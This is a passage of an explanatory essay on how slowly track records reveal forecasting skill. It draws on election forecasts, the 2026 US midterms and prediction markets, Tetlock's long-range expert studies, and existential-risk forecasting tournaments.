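The 75% comes from FiveThirtyEight's record of calling three of the four elections from 2008 to 2020 correctly. After one election, a forecaster with that accuracy has a 37.5% chance of being ahead of the pundit, a 12.5% chance of being behind and a 50% chance of a tie. A standard one-sided test of whether the forecaster beats 50%, with 5% significance and 80% power, takes about 23 elections, so using it instead of the simulated contest hardly changes the result.

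Grimmer and colleagues also compare forecasters who give probabilities, which carry more information than naming a winner. They imagine that the same election recurs every four years and that the favourite always has an 89% chance of winning, the figure FiveThirtyEight gave Joe Biden on the eve of the 2020 vote. An "oracle" who always says 89% needs only 7 elections to have a 95% chance of a better record than someone who always says 50%. It needs 123 elections (492 years) against a rival who always says 80%, and 647 elections (2,588 years) against one who always says 85%.

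The last figure is so large because the two forecasts are close together. On the Brier score, a forecast of 89% beats one of 85% only if the favourite wins more than 87% of the time, the midpoint between them. The true rate is 89%, so the oracle has a margin of only two percentage points, and it takes 647 elections before luck is unlikely to push the observed rate below 87%.

In their most realistic test, Grimmer and colleagues simulate state-by-state results for the whole country. They assume that FiveThirtyEight's 2020 model is correct, including how the states move together, and draw sequences of up to 1,000 elections from it. Four competitors repeat their published forecasts at every election: The Cycle, The Economist, the PredictIt market, and FiveThirtyEight's outdated 2016 forecast. All four must do worse than the 2020 model in the long run, because that model generates the results.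 The table gives the number of elections needed to tell each competitor apart from the 2020 model.

| Competitor | State Brier score | Share of states called correctly | Squared error in electoral votes | Absolute error in electoral votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FiveThirtyEight 2016 | 14 | 27 | 29 | 39 |
| The Cycle | 17 | 55 | 529 | 653 |
| The Economist | 21 | 317 | 302 | Over 1,000 |
| PredictIt | 22 | 23 | 33 | 44 |

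The simulation can't show which of these forecasts was best in reality, because its designers chose the winner. It does show that state results help a great deal. With them, 14 to 22 elections are enough on the Brier score, compared with hundreds for some of the national measures. Yet even detecting a forecaster who reuses the map from four years earlier takes 14 elections, or 56 years. In the simulation, polling, parties and voters also never change. If one method does better in some periods and worse in others, the wait will be longer.

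### Polls against fundamentals

Two schools of election forecasting have argued for years about which is more accurate. One relies mainly on polls, often up to the last day. The other uses "fundamentals", such as economic growth and the record of the party in power, and usually publishes its forecasts weeks or months before the vote. Grimmer and colleagues compare how many percentage points each school's forecasts missed the two-party share of the national vote by.

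| Year | Average of fundamentals forecasts | FiveThirtyEight | Princeton Election Consortium | The Economist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2008 | 2.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 | |
| 2012 | 1.3 | 0.7 | 0.9 | |
| 2016 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.9 | |
| 2020 | 0.1 | 1.8 | 0.4 | 2.1 |

Polls were clearly more accurate than fundamentals in the first two elections and clearly less accurate in the last two. Over all four, the average error was 1.0 points for fundamentals and 0.9 for polls, so by 2020 the results no longer supported declaring a winner, as someone might have done in 2012.

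The comparison slightly favors the fundamentals forecasts. Their figure for each year is an average of 10 to 16 forecasts, so errors in opposite directions cancel out, while each poll-based forecaster is scored individually. MacKay notes that a group's average forecast scores better than its members do on average. The starting year also matters, since the average fundamentals forecast missed by 5 points in 2000. Correcting for both problems still would not show that polls are better, because four elections are too few to tell.

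### Margins instead of winners

Andrew Gelman, a statistician at Columbia University who has helped build The Economist's forecasts, agrees with most of this. In *Why are we making probabilistic election forecasts?* (Gelman, 2024), he accepts that nobody will ever have enough data to rank reasonable forecasters, including his own team, by accuracy alone. But he objects to Grimmer and colleagues' comparison of forecasters with a coin-flipping pundit, because it uses only their predictions of the winner and leaves out their predictions of the size of the victory.

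A long list of correctly predicted winners can be very little evidence of skill, because landslides are easy to call and an election as close as the one in 2000 is nearly a coin toss. Gelman and colleagues have made a related criticism of the "13 keys to the presidency", a checklist whose supporters say it picked every winner for several decades. Anyone who looked at the economy or the late polls in 1984 would have favoured Ronald Reagan, who won in a landslide. In 1988 Michael Dukakis led in the polls for a time, but a political scientist told Gelman that the economy favoured George H. W. Bush, who won. A forecast of the vote share can be tested against every election, including landslides and near-ties.

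Suppose one forecaster typically misses the vote share by 2 points and another by 4, with independent errors that follow a bell curve. At 5% significance and 80% power, it would take about 16 elections to tell them apart. If the weaker forecaster typically misses by 2.5 points instead, it would take about 160. Scoring forecasts by margin makes it much easier to expose a crude method, but does little for a client choosing between two good ones.

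G. Elliott Morris, then running FiveThirtyEight's forecasts, suggested to Gelman that forecasts be compared with a "smarter pundit" instead of the coin, one who predicts that each state will vote as it did last time. Morris thought that losing to this pundit would be more worrying, and that scoring vote shares might show a difference much sooner. Grimmer and colleagues replied that it would take longer to show that a forecaster outperforms a better-informed pundit. A forecaster who started in 1980 and called 85% of winners correctly could not be distinguished even from the coin until 2028.

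They also argued that a forecast's accurate vote share does not justify its win probability. Arithmetic that Gelman and colleagues did in 2020 supports this. They supposed that a model expected Biden to get 54% of the two-party vote, give or take 2 points, and that he needed 51.7% to win the Electoral College. His chance of winning was then 87.5%. Lowering the expected vote by half a point cut it to 81.6%. A record of predicting vote shares to within a point or two can't show which probability was right.

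Gelman mostly concedes this and defends forecasting on other grounds. In his October 2024 Nature article, *Why forecast an election that's too close to call?*, he says past results can at least rule out the most overconfident forecasts, such as the 99% chance that some models gave Hillary Clinton in 2016. But FiveThirtyEight gave Donald Trump a 30% chance that year and the New York Times gave him 15%. His victory is only weak evidence for the higher number, since a 15% chance comes up about one time in seven.

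He thinks forecasts are mainly useful for showing how uncertain a race is and how little it has moved. By his rule of thumb, a 10-point change in a candidate's chance of winning reflects a swing of only 0.4 percentage points in the vote, which is too small for polls to measure reliably. He also argues that people will combine polls and economic data anyway, and would do it badly without models. That is a good reason to publish a forecast, but it doesn't help a reader decide whether to believe 60% or 70%.

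### Acting without proof

Daigle (2024), in *Election predictions can't be proven*, accepts the calculations but rejects the standard of proof behind them. Daigle, a mathematician at George Washington University, says that science needs strong proof because later work builds on its results, but most decisions can't wait for it. An investor who waited until it was certain which companies would succeed would be too late to invest. People can also judge a forecast by the forecaster's record in congressional races and the assumptions in the model. Grimmer and colleagues had considered such evidence and doubted it would help much, because a model that does well in other contests may not do well in presidential ones.

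Daigle's approach amounts to asking how much a forecaster's record should change your mind, rather than whether the forecaster has passed a test. Bayes' theorem gives the answer. Suppose a client thinks a forecaster is equally likely to be someone who is right 75% of the time or someone who is only flipping coins, and the forecaster then calls three elections out of four. A 75% forecaster has a 42% chance of getting exactly three right, and a coin-flipper has a 25% chance. The client's confidence that the forecaster has skill should therefore rise from 50% to about 63%.

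Suppose a client thinks a forecaster is equally likely to be someone who calls 75% of elections correctly or someone who guesses by coin flip. Four correct calls out of four would raise the probability that the forecaster is the 75% one to about 84%. If the alternative is a forecaster who is right 70% of the time instead of a coin flipper, three correct calls out of four would raise that probability from 50% to only 51%.

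So the record is worth something, and Daigle is right that a client with a decision to make should use it. But evidence accumulates just as slowly under a lower standard of proof. Starting from even odds, a client watching a forecaster who really is right 75% of the time would need a little over 20 elections on average to become 95% sure that the forecaster was not flipping coins. A client who began 90% sure, because serious forecasters use polls, would be 94% sure after the same three correct calls out of four, and nearly all of that confidence would come from knowing how the forecasts were made.

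### The midterms of November 2026

The American midterm elections on 3 November 2026 gave forecasters a new result to be judged on. Politico presented them as a test of prediction markets such as Kalshi and Polymarket, in a report quoted in Political Wire's *Prediction Markets’ Credibility ‘On the Line’ in Midterms* (2026). The Democrats won both the House of Representatives and the Senate. *US midterms 2026* (Fisher, 2026), written on election day, reported that markets and poll-based forecasts gave the Democrats a near-certain chance of winning the House and a likely win in the Senate.

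Two days later Morris, who by then ran a new site called FiftyPlusOne, published a comparison of forecasts, *FiftyPlusOne first among forecasters in calling 2026 U.S. House election*. The site had given the Democrats a 98% chance of winning the House, more than any competitor it tracked. Its Brier score of 0.0003 was the best of the group, and Decision Desk HQ, which had given them an 84% chance, came last with 0.026.

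After a single event, such a ranking just lists the forecasters in order of confidence. A person who had said 100% without looking at a poll would have come first. If a reader thought 98% and 84% were equally likely to be the right probability of a Democratic victory, then by Bayes' rule the victory should raise the reader's confidence in the 98% from 50% to 0.98/(0.98 + 0.84), or about 54%.

| Rival forecast | Chance given to a Democratic House | Confidence in FiftyPlusOne's 98% over the rival's figure | The same if Republicans had won |
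|---|---|---|---|
| Silver Bulletin | 96% | 50.5% | 33% |
| Polymarket | 94.5% | 51% | 27% |
| Kalshi | 94% | 51% | 25% |
| VoteHub | 89% | 52% | 15% |
| Decision Desk HQ | 84% | 54% | 11% |

The favourite won, so readers learned very little about which forecast was better. A Republican victory would have been far more informative, because it would have counted heavily against the 98% forecast. Readers would need to see the favourite win about 19 such elections in a row, or 38 years of House elections, to become 95% sure that 98% was a better number than 84%.

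The Senate result gave slightly more evidence about which forecasts were better than the House result did, because the Senate forecasts were further apart. FiftyPlusOne gave the Democrats a 79% chance, Silver Bulletin 82% and Polymarket 76%, while The Economist rated control of the chamber a toss-up. Someone who had thought a 79% forecast and a 50% forecast equally likely to be right should now be about 61% confident in the 79% forecast. The House and Senate results aren't independent, though, because the same national swing helped the Democrats in both chambers.

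Which forecast comes first also depends on which forecasts are compared. Focaldata's *US midterm elections 2026*, published on election day, gave the Democrats a 99% chance of winning the House and a 67% chance of winning the Senate. Morris's list of House forecasts does not include it. By Morris's method, it would have beaten FiftyPlusOne in the House but lost to it in the Senate. Morris admits that very small differences in modelling could have put any of several competitors first.

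FiftyPlusOne also reported that its forecast for control of Congress had beaten Kalshi's in both chambers on all 95 days from 1 August to the election. It beat Polymarket's on all 95 days for the Senate and on 93 for the House. The model gave the Democrats a higher chance of winning than Kalshi's price did throughout, and the Democrats won. If they had lost, the same forecasts would have been worse than Kalshi's on all 95 days. The 95 daily comparisons for each chamber share one outcome, so ρ is 1 and the effective number of observations is 95/(1 + 94) = 1.

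The campaign-long averages have a further weakness, because they seem to include about two months of forecasts from before the model's public release. Morris reports that the model gave the Democrats an average 89% chance of winning the House from late May onwards. But FiftyPlusOne's *Election forecast* (2026) introduced the model as brand new on 3 August, when it gave the Democrats an 85% chance of winning the House and a 55% chance of winning the Senate.

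Daily scores can even reward a bad model. *Political Prediction and the Wisdom of Crowds* (Sethi, Seager and colleagues, 2025) studied three statistical models and a prediction market in the American elections of 2024. Suppose a model overreacts to good polls for a candidate, so that its forecast predictably falls back soon afterwards. If that candidate wins, the overreaction improves the model's average daily Brier score. Sethi and colleagues prefer to test a model by whether a trader who believed it and bet accordingly would have made money. In 2024 none of the models beat the market on the main contract, though some did convincingly in less prominent races.

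Morris says that people betting on FiftyPlusOne's forecasts would have made money in 2026. Forecasting models lost to the betting market on the headline contract of 2024, but FiftyPlusOne's model beat the market on control of both chambers in 2026. Similarly, polls beat fundamentals and then lost to them. The small number of elections is enough to explain both reversals.

### What the markets added

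Commentators disagreed about how well prediction markets did in 2026. *Prediction markets vs. polls* (Williams, 2026), published the day after the vote, concluded that the markets had largely outperformed late polls at identifying winners in several key races. A few days before the vote, the Wall Street Journal had listed surprising results in Brazil, Serbia and Wisconsin, according to Political Wire's *Prediction Markets Keep Whiffing On Elections* (2026). Both pieces pick out particular races. Surprises should happen fairly often even when a market is well calibrated, so a list of them means little without the number of elections it came from.

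A New York Times analysis of the whole campaign, quoted in Political Wire's *How Accurate Were the Prediction Markets?* (2026), found that for most of the race the markets did no better than forecasts based on polls and other indicators. The markets did better as election day approached and the polls and forecasts went out of date. According to Morris (2026), in *The New York Times finds FiftyPlusOne was the most accurate forecaster*, the Times scored individual races and ranked FiftyPlusOne first over the whole cycle, but the markets overtook it in the final days.

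This pattern is at least plausible for reasons unrelated to 2026. Gelman had suggested in *political prediction and the wisdom of crowds* (2025) that markets should be better at using one-of-a-kind information, and models at using a steady flow of numbers such as polls. Traders can react to a scandal on the last weekend before an election, but a model's forecast won't reflect it until someone conducts a poll. Fisher notes, though, that polls inform the predictions of both, directly or indirectly, so a large polling error would probably have made both less accurate.

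Individual House races offer the best chance of separating skill from luck because there are so many of them. In *Polymarket vs FLIPR House predictions*, McClure (2026) compared Polymarket's prices with forecasts from FLIPR, the model behind Silver Bulletin, both taken the day before the election. Over the 415 districts with results and forecasts from both, Polymarket scored 0.0249 and FLIPR 0.0285, where lower is better. The gap of 0.0036 is about 1.5 times its standard error of 0.0024. McClure calls this an advantage for Polymarket, but not a decisive one.

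Even that may be too generous. McClure estimated the standard error by repeatedly redrawing districts at random from the 415, which treats them as independent. The three largest differences between the forecasts were all in North Carolina, so the districts probably aren't independent. If the correlation between districts were only 0.01, the 415 results would carry only as much information as about 81 independent ones, and the standard error would rise to 0.0054. Luck could then easily explain the gap. In 289 of the districts, the two scores differed by less than 0.001, so most of the races contributed almost nothing to the comparison.

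Before the vote, Ebanks, Katz and King asked readers of *ElectIt*, their forecast of every House and Senate seat, to judge the model's calibration across all the races rather than on any single one. They added that if the model made no mistakes, it would have been underconfident. Judging all the races together is sensible, but choosing between two good forecasters takes much longer. With the gap and spread that McClure found, the sample-size formula gives about 1,400 independent races. If races in the same election have a correlation of 0.01, reaching the equivalent of that number would take about 17 House elections, or 34 years. By then, neither Polymarket nor Silver's model is likely to work the way it did in 2026.

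## How accuracy falls as predictions reach further ahead

The House forecasts that McClure compared were made a day before the votes came in. Governments usually want to know about the next five, ten or thirty years, and few researchers have scored forecasts that reach that far. The existing records show that accuracy falls as forecasts reach further ahead, though much faster on some subjects than on others.

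### One to five years: Tetlock's experts

Between 1984 and 2003, Tetlock questioned 284 people who made their living commenting or advising on political and economic trends, and he published the results in *Expert Political Judgment*. In one typical question, he asked whether the majority party in a stable democracy would lose, keep or strengthen its majority two elections later. According to Collins, the experts rated each outcome from 0 to 10, and the three ratings had to add up to 10.

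Some writers say the experts made about 28,000 forecasts and others say 82,361, almost certainly because of this format. The larger number counts the three ratings for each question separately. Dividing it by three gives about 27,450 answered questions, which is close to 28,000 and to the 29,000 that Tetlock and colleagues later gave. There is less evidence than either count suggests, because experts who answered the same question were judged against the same outcome.

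The book contains little about the distant future. Experts made forecasts up to 25 years ahead, but by 2005 only a few of the ten-year questions had resolved, and none of the 25-year ones. It therefore compares "short-term" forecasts of one or two years with "long-term" forecasts of mostly three to five years, according to Open Philanthropy.

Within their own specialties, the experts struggled to do better than experts from other fields. On questions about the economy and changes of leader or policy, they also had trouble beating a formula that just projected the base rate forward. Their accuracy fell as they predicted further ahead, at a rate that depended on the region, the period and the kind of outcome.

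Many people have taken these findings to mean that experts did no better than chance, or than a chimpanzee throwing darts. The Forecasting Collaborative, a group of social scientists who ran their own tournaments, wrote in *Insights into the accuracy of social scientists' forecasts of societal change* (2023) that experts "often perform at chance levels" on political events. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues say the book did not show that experts did no better than chance.

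Chance and the base rate are different benchmarks. Suppose 10% of governments of a certain kind fall each year. Someone who gives every government a 50% chance of falling earns a Brier score of 0.25, and someone who gives every government a 10% chance earns 0.09. An expert who also scores 0.09 has done far better than chance but no better than the base rate.

Tetlock may have encouraged the confusion by writing that accuracy "declined toward chance five years out", which is easy to misremember as "declined to chance". When Muehlhauser looked up the scores for his Open Philanthropy review, he found a smaller drop between the short-term and long-term forecasts than he had assumed from the claim.

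The experts also had little reason to try hard. Tetlock had to promise them anonymity to get their cooperation, and nobody's successes or failures were made public. So the book measures how well experts forecast in ordinary conditions, and they may be able to do much better with practice and competition.

### One year: the Good Judgment Project

In a later tournament, from 2011 to 2015, IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence services, had five teams compete to give the most accurate probabilities on hundreds of questions about world events. Tetlock and the psychologist Barbara Mellers ran the winning team, the Good Judgment Project, which had thousands of volunteers. Each year they moved the most accurate 2% into elite teams and called them *superforecasters*. Tetlock and colleagues report that the superforecasters did not fall back towards the average, although some experts had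 predicted they soon would because they had merely been lucky.

The questions were short-range, though. According to AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project*, they generally concerned events more than a month and less than a year away. One was whether a violent incident in the South China Sea would kill someone in 2013. Most of the team's forecasts had horizons of one to six months. In the first two years, its best methods of combining forecasts were on the correct side of 50% in 86.2% of daily forecasts. That figure includes the last days before each question closed, when almost everybody was right.

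Open Philanthropy reproduces an unpublished chart from the project that shows how accuracy changed with the time left before a question closed. The measure is how well forecasters distinguished events that happened from those that didn't, where 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. About 375 days before closing, ordinary forecasters were roughly at chance, while superforecasters were still well above it. Superforecasters were less accurate at 125 days than closer to the closing date, but about as accurate at 375 days as at 125.

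Muehlhauser thinks these results are at least compatible with a fairly slow decline in accuracy beyond one year. But only questions that stayed open for more than a year could contribute to the 375-day figure, and they may have been easier or harder than questions that closed within a few months. We therefore can't tell from the chart how much of any difference in accuracy comes from predicting further ahead and how much comes from the questions being different.

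### Twenty-five years: bombs and borders

The 25-year forecasts came from a side project that few people expected to show any skill. In 1988 Tetlock asked 13 people how likely it was that particular countries would become declared nuclear powers within 5, 10 and 25 years. In 1997 he asked 34 people similar questions, and also whether particular borders would change through secession, war or negotiation. By 2022 the answers to all of these questions were known, and Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues scored the forecasts.

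The researchers had picked subjects that gave forecasters a reasonable chance. Borders and nuclear arsenals change slowly, so someone who understands the pressures on a country might see a change coming decades ahead. The researchers also left out countries that would have been too easy, such as Iceland. But forecasters spent only about a minute on each country and had to choose from eleven probabilities (0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1). A forecaster who thought an event had a 3% chance had to round it to zero, and 65% of all answers were zero.

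Four of the 13 forecasters in 1988 and 11 of the 34 in 1997 were specialists in nuclear weapons or their spread. On nuclear questions, the specialists' average Brier score was 0.034, compared with 0.057 for the other forecasters, who were highly educated generalists. On questions about borders, the nine specialists in that subject scored 0.097 and the others 0.092, a difference that luck could easily explain.

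| Subject | Horizon | Questions where the change happened | Always forecasting the base rate | Specialists | Others |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | 5 years | 2% | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.03 |
| | 10 years | 10% | 0.09 | 0.03 | 0.06 |
| | 25 years | 12% | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.08 |
| Borders | 5 years | 10% | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| | 10 years | 13% | 0.11 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| | 25 years | 23% | 0.17 | 0.15 | 0.15 |

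The base rate is an unusually hard benchmark to beat here because it uses the actual frequencies for the years in question, which nobody could have known in 1988 or 1997.

The average Brier score, where lower is better, worsened by about 0.002 for each extra year of horizon on nuclear weapons and by about 0.005 on borders. Part of the worsening on borders occurs because more borders change in 25 years than in five, and Brier scores tend to rise as an event becomes less rare, even if the forecaster is equally skilled. Comparing each score with that of the base-rate forecast for the same horizon removes much of this effect. On borders, the forecasters' score was about 36% lower than the base rate's at ten years but only about 12% lower at 25. The nuclear specialists' score was about 67% lower at ten years and still 50% lower at 25. These percentages are rough because the published scores have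 only two decimals, but the border forecasters appear to have lost most of their advantage by 25 years, unlike the nuclear specialists.

Specialists gave an average probability of 72% to the countries that became declared nuclear powers within 25 years and 9% to those that didn't. Non-specialists gave 52% and 13%. On borders, specialists did slightly worse than non-specialists. They gave 37% to the changes that happened and 14% to those that didn't, while non-specialists gave 41% and 14%.

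Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues think nuclear specialists may have had better science to work with. A country needs certain materials and facilities to build a bomb, and engineers understand these well. Political scientists have no comparable list of what it takes for a province to break away. This explanation is plausible, but the researchers thought of it after seeing the results, and they have only two topics to compare.

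Averaging many people's forecasts also improved accuracy, most of all at 25 years. A more elaborate method, designed to combine the different things forecasters know, worked best at 5 and 10 years, but a plain average was slightly better at 25. This is possibly because forecasters have no useful private knowledge about events that far ahead, and their disagreements are mostly random errors that cancel out.

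When the researchers rescored the forecasts as if Iran had acquired nuclear weapons between 2008 and 2022, the specialists' lead over the others rose slightly, from 0.40 to 0.43 standard deviations. When they assumed that Saudi Arabia, Iraq and Libya had also built nuclear weapons, the lead fell to 0.36.

A nuclear war would have reversed the ranking on a separate question. In 1997 the nuclear specialists gave an average chance of 5% that somebody would use a nuclear weapon in combat within ten years, and the others gave 13%. If somebody had done so in that time, the specialists' average Brier score on the 10- and 25-year versions of the question would have been 0.85, worse than the others' 0.73. People who expect calm score well in calm years, and until a war happens it is hard to know whether they judged the risk well or were lucky.

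### An advantage that rests on three countries

The evidence for the nuclear specialists' lead is weaker than it looks by the usual statistical test. By that test, luck would produce such a lead less than one time in a thousand, but the test treats 126 combinations of country, year of asking and horizon as separate pieces of evidence. The country became a declared nuclear power in only ten of them, five for Pakistan, three for North Korea and two for India. Pakistan's 1998 tests followed India's that year, so there were arguably only two independent events.

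By a rough estimate from the published averages and spreads, the ten combinations in which something happened account for nearly 60% of the specialists' lead, although they make up only 8% of all combinations. The rest comes from the specialists giving lower probabilities to countries that never declared a weapon.

A harsher check is to suppose that none of the three countries had tested a weapon. The specialists had given them high probabilities, so their average Brier score would have worsened from 0.034 to about 0.063. The generalists' score would have improved slightly, to about 0.051, making it the better of the two. By contrast, the researchers added a nuclear Iran, which could only help whichever group had thought it more likely.

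Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues considered whether India, Pakistan and North Korea might not have built nuclear weapons. In 2022 they consulted colleagues about how history could have gone differently, and only an Iranian bomb seemed at least moderately plausible to them. That judgment is reasonable, but people made it after seeing all three countries test weapons.

One specialist's comments from 1997 are better evidence against pure luck. The specialist was worried about South Asia and North Korea, thought that India and Pakistan were about to declare themselves nuclear powers, and put North Korea "5 to 10 years away". India and Pakistan tested nuclear weapons in 1998, and North Korea tested one in 2006. The researchers infer from the pattern of forecasts that most of the specialists thought much the same. If so, the specialists probably knew something that the generalists didn't. But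 people who share an analysis will be right or wrong together, so 15 specialists provide much less evidence than 15 independent tests of expertise would.

Sceptics can also object that the researchers chose slow-moving subjects in a fairly calm period, which the researchers admit. They still extended their curves to a century. They projected that border forecasters would do no better than answering 50% to everything after a little over fifty years, while nuclear specialists would still comfortably beat 50% after a hundred. These curves are little more than illustrations, because they rest on only three horizons and one stretch of history. Answering 50% is also a very weak strategy on the nuclear questions, since most countries on the list never build a bomb.

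The study therefore shows that some political outcomes can be predicted 25 years ahead, but it gives a client little reason to trust predictions that far ahead from specialists in other subjects.

### A year of social change

Advice about society often concerns gradual changes in attitudes, which are hard to capture with a yes-or-no question. The Forecasting Collaborative, led by the psychologist Igor Grossmann, tested forecasts of such changes during the first year of the COVID-19 pandemic. Teams of social scientists received more than three years of monthly American data on up to 12 measures, including support for each party, political polarisation, life satisfaction and racial bias. In May 2020, 86 teams predicted the monthly values for the next twelve months, and in November 120 teams predicted them for the next six.

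The organisers compared the social scientists' forecasts with three simple methods: using the historical average, extending a straight-line trend, and a "random walk", which starts from the latest value and adds changes drawn at random from the past. In the first tournament, the social scientists were significantly better than all three methods on only one of the 12 measures. In the second, they did so on five, all concerning racial or gender bias. Their errors on political polarisation in that tournament were about twice as large as those of the straight-line method.

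The organisers also gave the first tournament's data to 802 members of the public. The scientists did significantly better on four measures: life satisfaction, polarisation and two kinds of gender bias. There was no significant difference on the other eight.

Teams that used past data did better than those that relied on theory or intuition alone, and simple statistical models were more accurate than complicated ones. Teams that had published research on the subject or had competed in forecasting tournaments before did slightly better, but more confident teams were not more accurate.

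In the May forecasts, errors were larger for the first six months than for the last six, contrary to what would be expected. The average error fell from 3.16 to 2.59 on the organisers' scale, where 1 is the typical error of a one-month random walk before the pandemic. The likely reason is that many of the measures jumped when the pandemic began and then drifted back towards normal. Teams that had assumed no change were more accurate once the shock had faded.

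A fairer way to test the effect of forecasting further ahead is to compare forecasts for the same months. Teams that took part in both tournaments forecast November 2020 to April 2021 in the spring and again in the autumn. Their average error fell from 2.54 to 1.99. The organisers attribute the improvement to new data from the pandemic rather than to the shorter wait. The two are hard to separate in practice, because the main advantage of forecasting closer to an event is knowing more about what led up to it.

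Other research also suggests that the period being predicted can matter more than how far ahead the prediction reaches. *Predicting how US public opinion on moral issues will change* tested several ways of forecasting American views on 60 moral questions. All of them did considerably worse over the three years from 2018 to 2021 than over the four years from 2014 to 2018. A change in how the survey collected its data explains some of this, but opinion also seems to have moved more in the later period, especially on subjects such as free speech for racists. An adviser's record may therefore overstate her skill if it comes from a decade in which little changed.

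Grossmann's group ran a companion project that asked psychological scientists for individual judgments, without formal models or teamwork. He told PsyPost in *Mega project raises questions about psychological scientists accuracy in predicting societal change* (2023) that the results of the two projects were "similarly disappointing", but that the scientists were at least more aware than other people of how uncertain such predictions are.

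Some long-range errors may be fixable. Britain's National Institute of Economic and Social Research forecasts economic growth less accurately over long horizons, but *Assessing Forecast Accuracy* (Dixon, 2026) suggests that the cause may be steady optimism rather than a loss of information. If forecasts for two years ahead are usually too high by a similar amount, a client can subtract that amount. This would not work for the American rain forecasts, which become less able to distinguish rain from dry weather at longer horizons, because no adjustment can supply information the forecaster never had.

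### Whether a good short-run record identifies a good long-run forecaster

Nobody choosing an adviser today can wait until 2100 to see whose warnings were right. One shortcut is to find the people who forecast best over two or three years and trust their forecasts for the rest of the century. The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022, was partly an attempt to see whether this could work. Its 169 participants included superforecasters and specialists in AI, climate change, nuclear war or pandemics. They answered 172 questions, a few of them about the risk of human extinction or other catastrophes by 2100.

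By mid-2025, 38 of the near-term questions had resolved. Superforecasters and specialists were about equally accurate on them, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*. The most and least accurate groups in the tournament differed by only 0.18 standard deviations. A comparison group of educated members of the public did far worse, scoring at about the tournament's third percentile.

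Individual forecasters did not beat either of two simple rules, one assuming no change and the other extending the current trend. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* explains that many questions were about unlikely events that did not happen, or quantities that change slowly. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, but there was only weak evidence that the median beat the no-change rule and none that it beat the trend rule.

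Superforecasters and specialists both badly underestimated progress in AI. Four of the questions were about AI's results on tests of mathematics, general knowledge and reading, and when it would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. On average, superforecasters had given the actual outcomes a probability of 9.7%, and specialists 24.6%. AI systems reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025, which superforecasters had thought 2.3% likely and specialists 8.6%. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) cites an earlier exercise, covering 2021 to 2023, in which AI experts and superforecasters also underestimated progress.

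Specialists were less accurate than superforecasters on the climate questions, so they don't always see further ahead. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while superforecasters had expected $4.50 and specialists $3.50. Both groups also greatly overestimated how much carbon dioxide machines would capture from the air, and the specialists' estimate was nearly twice as high as the superforecasters'. Perhaps specialists tend to expect their own field to advance quickly, which helped them on AI and hurt them on climate technology.

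The institute then checked whether people with better short-run scores gave higher or lower estimates of the risks by 2100. It found no consistent pattern. The correlations were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant.

This result does not show whether good short-run forecasters are also good long-run forecasters. Researchers would have to compare people's short-run accuracy with their long-run accuracy to find out. Nobody can measure long-run accuracy yet, so they could only compare short-run accuracy with people's long-run forecasts.

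Suppose half the participants put the risk of some catastrophe by 2100 at 1% and the other half put it at 10%. If the best short-run forecasters are evenly divided between the two camps, their scores give no reason to prefer either figure, even if short-run skill carries over perfectly to long-run forecasts. If 70% of the best forecasters chose 1%, short-run accuracy would clearly be correlated with the lower estimate. But a correlation of any size would favour 1% only if short-run skill carries over to long-run forecasts, and whether it does is in doubt.

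Accuracy and long-run beliefs could still be related despite the near-zero correlations. Scores on 38 questions contain a lot of luck, especially when several questions depend on the same surprise about AI, and luck pulls correlations towards zero. If the true correlation between lasting skill and beliefs about 2100 were 0.3, but only a fifth of the variation in people's scores reflected lasting skill, researchers should expect to observe a correlation of 0.3 × √0.2, or about 0.13. With 169 people, the standard error is about 0.08, so a study of this size would miss the link more than half the time.

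*Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that the people most worried about AI made especially extreme long-range forecasts, but not especially extreme short-range ones. If two camps expect similar things by 2025 and very different things by 2100, the events of 2025 can do little to settle their argument. Four months of discussion didn't change either side's views much, even though participants had incentives to share their best arguments.

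In forecasts made in 1997, nuclear specialists had the better record on nuclear war over the first 25 years, because they had given it a lower probability and it did not happen. But Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues found that the two groups gave similar forecasts for the full 100 years. On average, the specialists put the probability of nuclear war at 40% and the other forecasters put it at 42%. Knowing which group had been more accurate so far therefore did not help in estimating the risk by 2097.

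The same study offers some evidence that early accuracy lasts. Accuracy declined more slowly on nuclear weapons, where specialists had an early lead, than on borders, where they had none. But this compares only two subjects, and the forecast periods overlap. A forecaster who correctly expected Pakistan to declare itself a nuclear power within five years of 1997 also got credit for it at ten and 25 years, so some link between short-run and long-run scores was inevitable. A cleaner test would score people separately on what happened in the first five years and on changes that came only later.

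The next group of questions from the 2022 tournament resolves in 2030. The institute will then be able to test directly whether the people who did well over three years also did well over eight, on subjects such as global temperature and the cost of hydrogen. The results will probably do much less to settle the argument about catastrophe. Most participants thought a catastrophe by 2030 very unlikely, so almost everyone will have been right if none happens.

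## Advice about what to do, when only one option is tried

Unlike the tournament questions that resolve in 2030, many of the forecasts behind policy advice will never resolve, because they are about options that nobody tried.

A minister deciding whether to raise the minimum wage wants to know what will happen to jobs if she does and if she doesn't. An adviser can answer with two *conditional forecasts*, which say what will happen if a stated action or event occurs. Suppose he forecasts a 30% chance that youth unemployment will pass 12% next year if she raises the wage, and a 20% chance if she doesn't. If she raises it, the 30% forecast can be scored against the actual unemployment rate, but the 20% forecast is void because there is no outcome to compare it with. Nobody can then score the ten-point difference between the forecasts, which is what the minister based her decision on.

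Marta, the lawyer who advised against giving extra seats to the largest party, has the same problem. If parliament takes her advice, there will be no election under the new rules, so her question about two-thirds of the seats is void. People can still check whether the democracy index fell or the government took over court appointments, but that will test only her base rates of 15% and 5%. If nothing bad happens, the reform's supporters can say that nothing bad would have happened with it either. Her track record therefore shows less about whether her warnings were right as clients heed them more often.

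A country deciding on a new voting system usually sees the result of only one option, whereas simulations can run both and policy experiments can try each on different groups of people.

### How an adviser can gain by misleading her client

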